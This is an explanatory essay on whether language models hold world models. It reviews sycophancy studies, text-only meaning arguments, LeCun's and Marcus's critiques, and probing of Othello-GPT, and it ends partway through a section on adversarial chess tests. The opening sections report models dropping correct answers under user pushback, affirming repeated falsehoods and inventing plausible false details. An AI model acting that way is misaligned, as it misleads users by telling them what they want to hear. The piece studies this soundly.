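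Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. A model sometimes changes its answer even without pushback, so they also ran a control with that line deleted and everything else the same. The effect of the pushback is the difference in how often the models changed their answers with and without it.

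Their first set of questions consisted of 240 short stories in which the model had to judge whether an action was wrong. The effects for four of the models, in percentage points, were:

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

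The models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score is not very informative. Both kinds worked much better on stories where a model's 21 repeated answers had varied, with an effect nearly 40 points larger than on stories where all 21 had agreed. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as neither kind changed its answers even on the stories where it was least certain.

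Changing one's mind about a moral question isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang tested six models on questions with a right answer. Each question used a short program that updates two counters over several rounds, and the models had to say whether one counter ended above a given value. On these questions, pushback could correct a wrong answer or overturn a right one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly used pushback to correct itself. When the user stated the opposite opinion, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Without pushback, 15% of its replies included visible calculations. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, 70% to 91% did, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. The pushback seems to have made the model redo the calculation.

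Claude Haiku 4.5 did nearly the opposite. It gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones, and when it replied to the opposing opinion without any visible calculation, it switched 98% of the time. Even if some of its right answers were lucky guesses, that wouldn't explain why it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

The researchers then gave Sonnet 4.6 complete workings for 21 of these problems, either correct or with an error in one round. The user disputed the workings in one of two ways. Sonnet 4.6 corrected the faulty workings in 57% of replies to the first form of dispute and 38% to the second, and abandoned the correct ones in 6% and 4%. So it was responding to more than the user's disapproval, though it still left many errors in place. Nine of the 11 models in the study ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, and some might do better with more.

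### Questions that take a falsehood for granted

A false premise can be harder to notice than a suggested answer because the user doesn't ask whether it is true. For example, answering "When did Sydney become the capital of Australia?" with any date wrongly implies that Sydney is the capital.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested how Minerva-7B, a small open model, responds to false claims in prompts. It matched each of 25 facts with a falsehood and asserted each falsehood in five ways. The model answered 29 of the resulting 125 prompts wrongly. It was wrong on 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed the falsehood, compared with three when the prompt stated it as a premise. The paired results imply that 16 of the falsehoods misled the model only when presupposed, and one only when stated. The model correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises.

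For 25 of the 29 wrong answers, the researchers could read the true answer from the model's internal activations. Together with the difference between the two wordings, this makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of the errors, though the activations alone don't prove that the model could have used the answer. A 7-billion-parameter model is much weaker than current commercial models, so its error rate is weak evidence about theirs.

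Commercial models can make similar mistakes. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) nudged them towards claims about films and novels that the models had judged false. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, models that invented a reference to Hitler in a film often added accurate historical details about him, which made the scene more believable.

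### The same false statement up to 50 times

Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models up to 50 times in the same conversation (*Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure*, *Scientific Reports*, 2026).

GPT-3.5 did worst. Financial Express reports that it rejected 96 of the statements at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 conversations, it alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Under repetition, GPT-3.5 affirmed false statements 12.3% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would be four replies out of 5,000 if the researchers repeated every statement 50 times.

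The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. The oldest of the seven, GPT-3.5, dates from 2022, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, said that the work had taken three years and that the same faults were still there. His study can't show that models from 2026 have these faults, and the large gap between the results of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem.

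All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics, which fits the results about loosely held answers. The researchers also measured how the models responded to increasingly argumentative prompts. DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, but in *Study*, a University of Arizona news release, Kelley attributes this mostly to sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably.

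Four of the models, including GPT-4o, corrected every false affirmation that the researchers showed them again in a new conversation. For at least those models, the earlier conversation had affected the answer but had not removed the knowledge needed to correct it.

Psychologists have known since 1977 that repetition also affects people, who find a statement more believable if they have seen it before, even without evidence for it. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that more repetitions strengthen this "illusory truth effect", but that it doesn't appear if people judge whether the statement is true when they first see it. GPT-3.5 rejected most of the statements at first but still came to accept some of them, so it may have been reacting to the pressure of the conversation rather than to the familiarity that misleads people.

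### Whether a world model would resist

A wrong answer to a misleading prompt is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than an ordinary wrong answer. A model that answers "Paris" to the plain question and "London" after a hint has the information but fails to use it, unless the first answer was a lucky guess. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, so researchers need to ask more than once or check how confident the model is in its answer.

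A sceptic can reply that knowledge this easy to override doesn't amount to a world model, because a stable model of the world would withstand misleading prompts. For example, somebody who knows how the streets connect won't get lost just because a stranger says the library is the other way.

People also give way. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all chosen the same wrong line. People on their own almost never made a mistake, but in the group they gave the actors' answer about a third of the time. So people can give way even when they have a good model of the situation. However, some of the small models in Yao and colleagues' study gave way far more often, and to a single user, so the comparison doesn't show that people and models give way for the same reasons.

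The differences between models are a bigger problem for the sceptic's argument. When a user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the versions further trained as assistants changed theirs more often. That training changed accuracy by only a few points on three of the four question sets. If the models gave way because predicting text had left them without a world model, the base models should have changed their answers at least as often. It is much more likely that the assistant training taught the models to comply.

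Resistance to objections isn't good evidence of a world model either. A look-up table would ignore every objection, including the correct ones, and Yao and colleagues point out that a firm model keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore distinguishes giving up a right answer without new evidence from correcting a wrong answer in response to evidence, and argues that training a model not to do the first can make it worse at the second.

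A better test is whether a model changes its answer when it should and otherwise keeps it. On the counter problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this fairly well and Claude Haiku 4.5 did it badly. Both are language models from the same company, so Haiku's failure can't be an inevitable result of learning to predict text. The sceptic's reply is more convincing when applied to Haiku, because whatever it had worked out about the counters had little effect on its answer once the user disagreed.

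## The argument that predicting text leaves a model without explicit world knowledge

People who say that misleading prompts expose a missing world model often rely on one of at least three more general arguments. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text alone can't teach meaning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that a system that predicts tokens can't work out the consequences of actions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models keep no stable record of the facts. The arguments are independent of one another and predict different errors.

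### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of things that speakers intend to communicate. A pair $(e, i)$ belongs to $M$ if a speaker can use $e$ to convey $i$. Understanding "Open the window!" means recovering the speaker's intention, which concerns an actual window. Their argument is roughly this:

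1. A language model, in the strict sense of a system trained only to predict text, learns only from form.
2. Meaning connects form to something that isn't form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn that connection.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Bender and Koller support with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make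 a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same request.

In another of their examples, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In a third, it learns from English text and unlabelled photographs, and then has to count the jumping dogs in a photograph. They agree that these tests are unfair, and say their point is that the training data lack what the tests require.

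They also concede that real Java code contains unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these. They add that a developer would have to give the learner the ability to recognise and interpret the tests. But unit tests are text too, and it isn't obvious why a learner that is good enough at finding patterns couldn't discover what they are for. Ordinary English has rough equivalents, such as recipes that describe what happens if you leave out the eggs.

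### Whether text reveals what produced it

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network trained to predict it learns more and more about people and their situations. Bender and Koller also describe text as a projection, but of what speakers mean. They think reconstructing the original from the projection is hopeless, whereas Sutskever thinks a network does this as it trains.

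Both may be partly right. Suppose somebody who has never seen the sea studies decades of tide tables. She could work out that the numbers are the sum of several regular oscillations, and then predict next year's tides, much as Kelvin's machine did. But she couldn't learn from the tables that they describe water, so she would know the structure of the tides without knowing what has that structure. The octopus might similarly learn how ropes, tension and flying coconuts are related and still be unable to pick out a coconut on a beach.

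Bender and Koller's argument is strongest about picking out the coconut, but the debate about world models is mostly about the structure, where their case is weaker. They say that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say, but this ignores that it could learn a general rule. They also tried "Three plus five equals" on GPT-2, got answers such as "seven" and "ten", and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. In the same year, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text and could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples.

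Several replies also try to close the gap between words and things. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes its better point when it argues that nobody has shown in advance what can't be learned from language. It also objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already have some idea of communication, but the story would work with an octopus that had no motive at all. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's representations of images and find the right visual concept for a word. This suggests that text and images share a good deal of structure. But if the researchers need labelled pairs to fit the mapping, the pairs supply the connection that Bender and Koller say is missing. A mapping found without pairs would be a much more direct answer to their example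 with the photographs.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, show that the answer also depends on one's theory of meaning. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, people can refer to somebody they know almost nothing about, because a chain of speakers links their use of the name to the person first given it. A language model's words might inherit such links from the people who wrote its training data. Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as the previous one did, and philosophers disagree about whether a model needs such an intention. Other theories hold that a concept's meaning comes from its role in inference. A model could then learn "justice" from text, since the word doesn't name an object one could point at. However, Ned Block's version also requires links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't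 have in any straightforward sense.

Whether a model's words refer to real things does not determine how it will answer the car wash question. A model whose word "car" refers to real cars could still wrongly recommend walking, and the octopus could give the right advice if it had learned from messages that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

The first premise also no longer describes today's chatbots. Bender and Koller say that their argument doesn't apply to models trained on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data specify how pieces of text relate. Today's chatbots have had much more training of that general kind, and many have also learned from images. Millière and Buckner discuss a proposal that training on human ratings is especially important, because it favours internal states that help produce factually accurate answers. If that's right, training on ratings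 gives those states the function of representing the world, which training to predict text might not do.

### Predicting tokens and predicting states

LeCun set out his position in a 2022 paper, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, a draft opinion paper that defends language models, presents it roughly as follows:

1. To plan, a system must predict how the state of the world would change under each action it could take.
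2. A language model predicts tokens, not states of the world.
3. So a language model can't plan, and reaching general intelligence requires a different design.

LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have also written that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system close to human intelligence. (LeCun's separate argument that errors build up as an answer gets longer doesn't depend on these premises.)

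He prefers a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It turns an observation into a compressed internal description, then predicts the next description from the current one and an action. If a robot is about to push a cup to the left, the model predicts that the cup will be further left, without having to predict every pixel of the resulting image.

The car wash question needs just one step of this. The user and the car both start at home. Walking takes the user to the car wash but leaves the car at home, so nobody can wash it, while driving takes both there. A system that compared these two outcomes before answering wouldn't recommend walking.

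The weak point is the second premise, which describes a language model's output but not the computation that produces it. Concluding that a network only predicts tokens because developers trained it to predict tokens is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. They object that most models get further training with other aims, and that a training objective doesn't fully describe what the resulting system does. A student who studies chemistry only to pass a multiple-choice exam may still learn some chemistry. The best-known example among neural networks is Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board.

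But this reply only refutes the claim that planning is impossible in principle. Millière and Buckner distinguish a representation that guides the next output from one that a system can run "offline" to try out possible futures, and they know of no evidence that Othello-GPT has the second kind. Whether large language models have it is an open empirical question, and LeCun may still be right.

#### Dubois's formal claim

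Dubois goes further and claims that every language model already is a world model, though a very restricted one. A world model in his sense has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition function $T$ that gives the next state. For a language model with vocabulary $V$, he sets

$$S = V^*, \qquad A = V, \qquad T(s, a) = s \cdot a,$$

where $V^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of tokens and $s \cdot a$ is the sequence $s$ with the token $a$ added at the end. If the state is "The car is" and the action is "dirty", the next state is "The car is dirty". The network supplies only the probability of choosing each action.

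The mathematics is correct but proves very little, because the "world" is a piece of text and the transition function just adds a word to it. A program that picked words at random would also fit the definition. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in how the model chooses its next token, so the interesting question is still whether that choice depends on anything like a model of cars.

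Dubois's comparison of language models with more general world models is more useful. A language model's state consists of tokens, and it acts one token at a time. It has no stored variable for the situation, so it has to work the situation out again from the text on each pass. Dubois thinks developers could relax these limits gradually by training models to predict several tokens at once, then a summary of the text to come, and then their own next internal state. All of these steps can use ordinary internet text. The last step, to JEPA, needs records of what happened after particular actions, and he estimates there are about $10^9$ such samples, compared with $10^{13}$ tokens of text. He agrees with LeCun that current language models can't do the kind of planning that JEPA is meant for.

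### Records of the facts

Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay from June 2025, has a stricter idea of a world model. He means a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things. An address database is one example, and so is the part of a video game that stores where each character is. Even an ant, he points out, keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders, so that it can return directly to its nest. His argument comes down to this:

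1. Reliable thinking about a domain requires such a representation.
2. Nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores what it knows about a given person, or to the procedure that updates it.
3. Language models make errors that such a representation would prevent.
4. So they lack world models, and this explains many of their errors.

Most of Marcus's evidence is a list of errors made by language models. ChatGPT called the actor Harry Shearer British, though the first page of his Wikipedia article gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. The Chicago Sun-Times printed an AI-generated summer reading list with real authors and invented books. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. Marcus also played noughts and crosses against Grok 3, using the letters y and z instead of the usual symbols. He won in four moves, but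 Grok didn't detect the win and kept playing.

Misremembering where an actor comes from is weak evidence that a language model has no model of the world, because people have one and still make such mistakes. The chess example is much better, because the language model stated the rule and then broke it, and because the board is a small world with exact rules.

Marcus finds it astonishing how far language models get without explicit world models, accepts that the Othello result is solid, and calls web search a partial workaround. His second premise is correct about explicit records, but it doesn't establish that models "lack world models", since a network can store information in a form that nobody has yet learned to read. According to Millière and Buckner, a representation must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information to guide what it does. Both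 a database entry and a pattern of activations spread over thousands of artificial neurons can meet these conditions.

### Chess since Marcus's essay

Marcus also cites the French computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four and six moves. When GPT-5 came out that August, Marcus wrote that the problems he had described were still there. In December, *LLM Chess* (2025) tested more than 50 models. Only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, even though models could ask for a list of the legal moves. The low-effort version of o3, rated 758, was still a weak player.

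In other games, o3 has almost always chosen legal moves. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, lists how many of each model's moves were legal at the first attempt. These are some of the figures from mid-November 2026:

| Model | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
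| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 369 | 53.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |

If each move a model attempts has probability $q$ of being legal, its chance of getting through 40 moves without an illegal attempt is $q^{40}$. That chance is about 0.4% for GPT-4 and about 82% for GPT-6 Astra. The calculation assumes that every move is equally likely to be illegal, which probably isn't true, but it shows that even a small error rate per move leads to an illegal attempt in a fair number of games.

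The most surprising entry is GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a three-year-old model that doesn't write out any reasoning. It makes legal moves about as often as GPT-6 Astra and far more often than the chat model from its own family. Illegal moves therefore can't be an inevitable result of learning to predict text.

The leaderboard doesn't fully answer Marcus's argument, because chessbenchllm shows the models the current position and the moves so far before every move. A good score means that a model can apply the rules to a board it is shown, but Marcus mainly doubts that models can keep track of the board themselves. Giving models only the list of moves would test this. If o3 then made many more illegal moves, that would support his argument.

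A chatbot could also avoid the problem by using ordinary chess software to track the board and checking it before each move. The system would then have an explicit world model, even if the network didn't. This works, but relying on it means accepting much of Marcus's argument. He points out that the leading chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with ordinary code that generates the possible moves.

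Storing facts explicitly also wouldn't help much with the car wash question. A file recording that the car is in the driveway helps only if the model checks it. This is the frame problem again, since storing facts doesn't determine which ones are relevant.

### What Mitchell would count as a world model

Mitchell's account in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* is less sweeping than the others. She says a world model should be compressed and capture causes, and that a person or machine should be able to run it to get predictions. Her example is a photograph of a street with a woman on her phone, a man and a dog. A driver seeing this scene could guess who belongs with whom, predict what they will do next, and say what would probably happen if the driver honked.

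Mitchell thinks language models may have maps and orreries, but these fall short of that standard because they don't capture causes. Her evidence for the maps is that models can learn where places are from the words that appear near their names, and for the orreries, that models can follow who is doing what in a story.

She adds that maps and orreries are useful only to somebody who can read them, and asks what fills that role inside a brain or a network. This seems especially relevant to misleading prompts, because a network could contain a good map and still not use it when a question includes the detail that the car wash is only 50 metres away.

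### From an error to a missing model

An error is good evidence that a network lacks a world model only if a network that had one would be much less likely to make it. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the network has no usable model of the situation, $W$ the hypothesis that it has one, and $E$ the error. Then

$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(W \mid E)} = \frac{P(N)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid W)}.$$

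Suppose, for illustration, that a network without a world model would recommend walking 90% of the time, and that one with a world model would make the same mistake 60% of the time because the short distance distracts it. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so one wrong answer would raise someone's confidence that the network lacks a world model from 50% to 60%. Asking the same question ten more times adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same distraction affects every run.

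Researchers can learn more by examining what the network represents when it makes the mistake. Millière and Buckner describe a test for this. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject, but the model continues it with a plural verb. A probe may show that the model's activations encode the subject as plural. If changing only that encoding to singular corrects the verb, the model probably had a representation of the subject that was wrong in this case.

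If the probe detects "singular" but the model still produces a plural verb, the information was in the network but apparently had too little influence on the output. The same usually seemed to be true of the small model Minerva-7B when a false claim misled it. The error starts to look like a missing representation only if good probes fail to find the information in several parts of the network.

World knowledge can even cause mistakes in reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models develop a general mechanism for syllogisms (arguments such as the one about roses and flowers), which works the same way whatever the subject. When a conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world, knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override this mechanism, and the model then gets the logic wrong.

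The three arguments also differ in which failures they predict:

| Argument | Errors it predicts | Results it doesn't explain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller: text alone can't teach meaning | Failures when a new situation requires connecting words to things | Right answers that become wrong after a hint | A text-only model that copes with new practical problems |
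| LeCun: predicting tokens isn't predicting states | Failures to foresee what an action will change | The five small kiwis, where there is no action to choose | Reliable planning in unfamiliar settings without outside tools |
| Marcus: no stable record of the facts | Facts that change between conversations, and illegal moves as a game goes on | A preference for walking that weakens smoothly with distance | Long games played legally from the list of moves alone |

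The car wash question fits LeCun's argument best, because answering it correctly requires foreseeing where the car will be. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed, so it could work out the consequence when prompted. The nested sentences about waiters and mailmen are harder to explain with any of the three arguments. Extended thinking more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy about who did what in the most deeply nested implausible sentences, but it gave the model no new contact with the world and no built-in place to store facts. The written steps may have served as a temporary record of who did what, but if so, a model that predicts tokens can make such a record itself.

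Bender and Koller's argument is the hardest to test. They say that if translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as systems trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that this result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, no behaviour could count as evidence against the argument, and it doesn't predict how language models will behave.

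### Systems with a built-in world model

If language models fail because they lack an explicit world model, systems that have one should do better. LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting its own internal representations of hidden parts of the video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is evidence that learning to predict the effects of actions is useful for acting. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs (for "advanced machine intelligence"), to develop systems of this kind.

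V-JEPA 2 can't answer the car wash question by itself, because it processes video and doesn't produce text. Meta connected it to a language model to answer questions about videos, but the language model writes the answer and could still be misled by the wording. Neither AMI Labs nor anybody else seems to have published results showing that a video-trained world model improves answers to everyday questions with hidden constraints. A good test would be to give the pairs in CORE-100 to the same language model with and without the world model, and check whether its selectivity rises.

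Learning from video doesn't guarantee a stable model either. Marcus opens his essay with a computer-generated clip in which a chess player reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways. Millière and Buckner discuss a view that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representing it depends on whether training rewards a system for doing so accurately.

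Even if LeCun's JEPA succeeds, it might not satisfy Marcus. JEPA has a separate component for predicting what happens next, so its world model is explicit in that respect. But what the component learns is spread through its weights, so nobody can look inside and find an entry for an object such as a cup. Marcus wants a model to represent particular things and their properties, as a physics engine does, and he doubts that a function that only predicts the next state will be enough.

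## Board positions inside a network trained on Othello moves

A board game is a cleaner test of these arguments than everyday questions are, because its state is exact and a simple program can compute it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on lists of moves from the game Othello, without ever showing it a board, and then looked for the board inside the network. (Kenneth Li, the first author, later proposed the definition of a world model with Viégas and Wattenberg.)

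### Learning from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, but the list of moves records only where the new disc went.

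The network, Othello-GPT, has the same basic design as GPT-2 but only about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input contains no explicit description of the board or of which squares are adjacent, such as C4 and C5. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

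The researchers then gave each version unfinished games it hadn't seen and checked whether the next move it predicted as most likely was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To rule out memorisation, the researchers also trained a version on data without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. Legal moves seem to be harder to predict after a player has to pass, which the list of moves doesn't mark. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined the published network, found that 99.94% of its predictions were legal overall, but only 98.67% just after a pass.

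### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Their best probe, a tiny two-layer network, was wrong on 1.7% of squares in the version trained on random games. In the version trained on championship games, the lowest error was 9.4%. A two-layer probe was wrong on about 26% of squares when trained on activations from a network with random weights, so training had made the board much easier to read.

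A commenter on *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* asked why being able to read the board from the network should count as evidence of a world model, since any list of moves determines the board anyway. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the probe used to read the board, rather than the network, might have computed it.

### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues therefore changed the board inside the network to see whether its predictions changed. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White now has three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6. If D5 were still white, the legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. A network that uses its internal board should therefore predict this second set of moves when researchers change D5 back to white in its activations, even though the list of moves it receives still contains only C5.

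The intervention works like this:

1. The researchers run the network on an unfinished game and read the board with the probe.
2. They choose a target board that differs in one square.
3. At the fourth of the eight layers, they adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the target board.
4. They let the network compute the next layer, adjust the activations again, and repeat this up to the last layer.
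5. They compare the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the target board.

Each small step in the adjustment is

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $x$ is the activations, $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The researchers repeat the adjustment because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the network restored the original disc in the very next layer and stopped doing so only after further adjustments.

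The score compares the target board's $N$ legal moves with the network's $N$ most likely moves. It is the number of illegal moves on the network's list plus the number of legal moves missing from it, so each mistake counts twice. Over 1,000 boards, the average score was 0.12 with the intervention, or about one wrong move for every 17 boards, and 2.68 without it. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 with the intervention and 2.59 without it.

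This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. The researchers changed only the internal board and kept the list of moves the same, so the activations they altered must have caused the change in the predictions. The impossible boards also answer the commenter's objection, because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

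### "Mine" and "yours"

The simplest kind of probe initially failed. A linear probe computes

$$p(x) = \operatorname{softmax}(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a table of learned weights. For each square, it gives every activation a weight, adds up the results to get one score for each possible answer, and turns the three scores into probabilities. In Li and colleagues' tests, linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. They concluded that the network stored the board in a more complicated form.

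Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had low accuracy because of the choice of labels. When they trained linear probes to classify each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", instead of black or white, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. This coding suits the task, since the rules are the same for both players. A linear probe can't work out a disc's color from it, because the labels swap after every move and a weighted sum can't reverse them according to whose turn it is.

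A linear probe is too simple to work out the board by itself, so this result largely removes the worry about the probe doing the network's job. It also made the intervention simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_{\text{mine}}.$$

The average error was 0.10 with the intervention and 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction could also erase a disc, with an average error of 0.02.

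But accuracy alone overstates how much the network has worked out. The linear probe was already about 91% accurate at the first layer, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that such a probe succeeded even on a network with only one layer. Many squares are easy to predict because the moves directly show which ones are occupied and who first played there, so the network only has to work out the changes of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares the probes with what one could predict from the moves without flipping any discs. By this stricter standard, too, the case for a world model is strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

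### A board built from many local rules

The network can't follow an Othello game the way people usually do, by updating the board after each move. A game can last 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers, and by the time it has worked out one position, it is too late to use the result in computing the next.

Nanda and colleagues found an early sign that the network uses more than one method to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may use shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. It still uses the board then, because changing a disc changed the predictions almost as reliably as it did earlier in the game.

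In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on LessWrong in 2024, researchers concluded that the network computes the board from many independent rules, each covering a small area. One rule is roughly that if somebody plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong. Other rules then outweigh it, and the network reaches the correct answer a few layers later.

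The network seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. A move to a square is legal if the right pattern of discs lies in a line from it, and Othello has 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 artificial neurons that detected one or more of these patterns almost perfectly. Each neuron has a small effect on the result. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probabilities of other moves barely changed.

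The network represents the board and uses it, but perhaps doesn't have one general procedure for computing it. A large collection of local rules can be right in nearly every position but, unlike a short program that applied the rules of Othello, fail when an unusual position triggers the wrong combination. The researchers suggest that this could explain the network's rare illegal moves, but they hadn't tested this and couldn't rule out that the network also contains a general procedure.

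One commenter objected that the contrast between heuristics and a general procedure is less clear than it looks. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a mass of unrelated rules if a machine did them all at once. The important question would then be whether a short description could generate all the rules. The objection is fair for the pattern neurons, since checking every pattern is a sound method. It is less convincing for the A4 rule, which gives wrong answers that other rules have to correct.

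Networks can also learn more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best moves later in the game, and that its choice of move in some positions depends on those representations. This look-ahead is closer to the planning that LeCun says language models can't do. But Leela learned to play chess well and receives the board as input, so it isn't an example of planning learned from predicting text.

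### Chess networks under attack

An average error rate can hide failures that occur only in unusual positions. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for such failures by playing chess against 24 networks trained on lists of moves. They call a network sound if it always continues a legal game with a legal move, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

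The networks each had 86 million parameters and differed in their training games and objectives. Some learned only to predict the next move in a game, and others learned to give equal probability to all the legal moves at each step. The researchers also trained versions of both kinds to report the board position at the same time.

Each test began with ten moves from a training game. The attacker then played White and the network played Black. On each turn, the attacker checked how the network would respond to every legal move and chose the one after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeded if the network made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

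A variant of this attack, which adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies, succeeded in these percentages of 1,000 games:

| Training games | Network learned the next move | Network learned all legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.4 | 96.7 |
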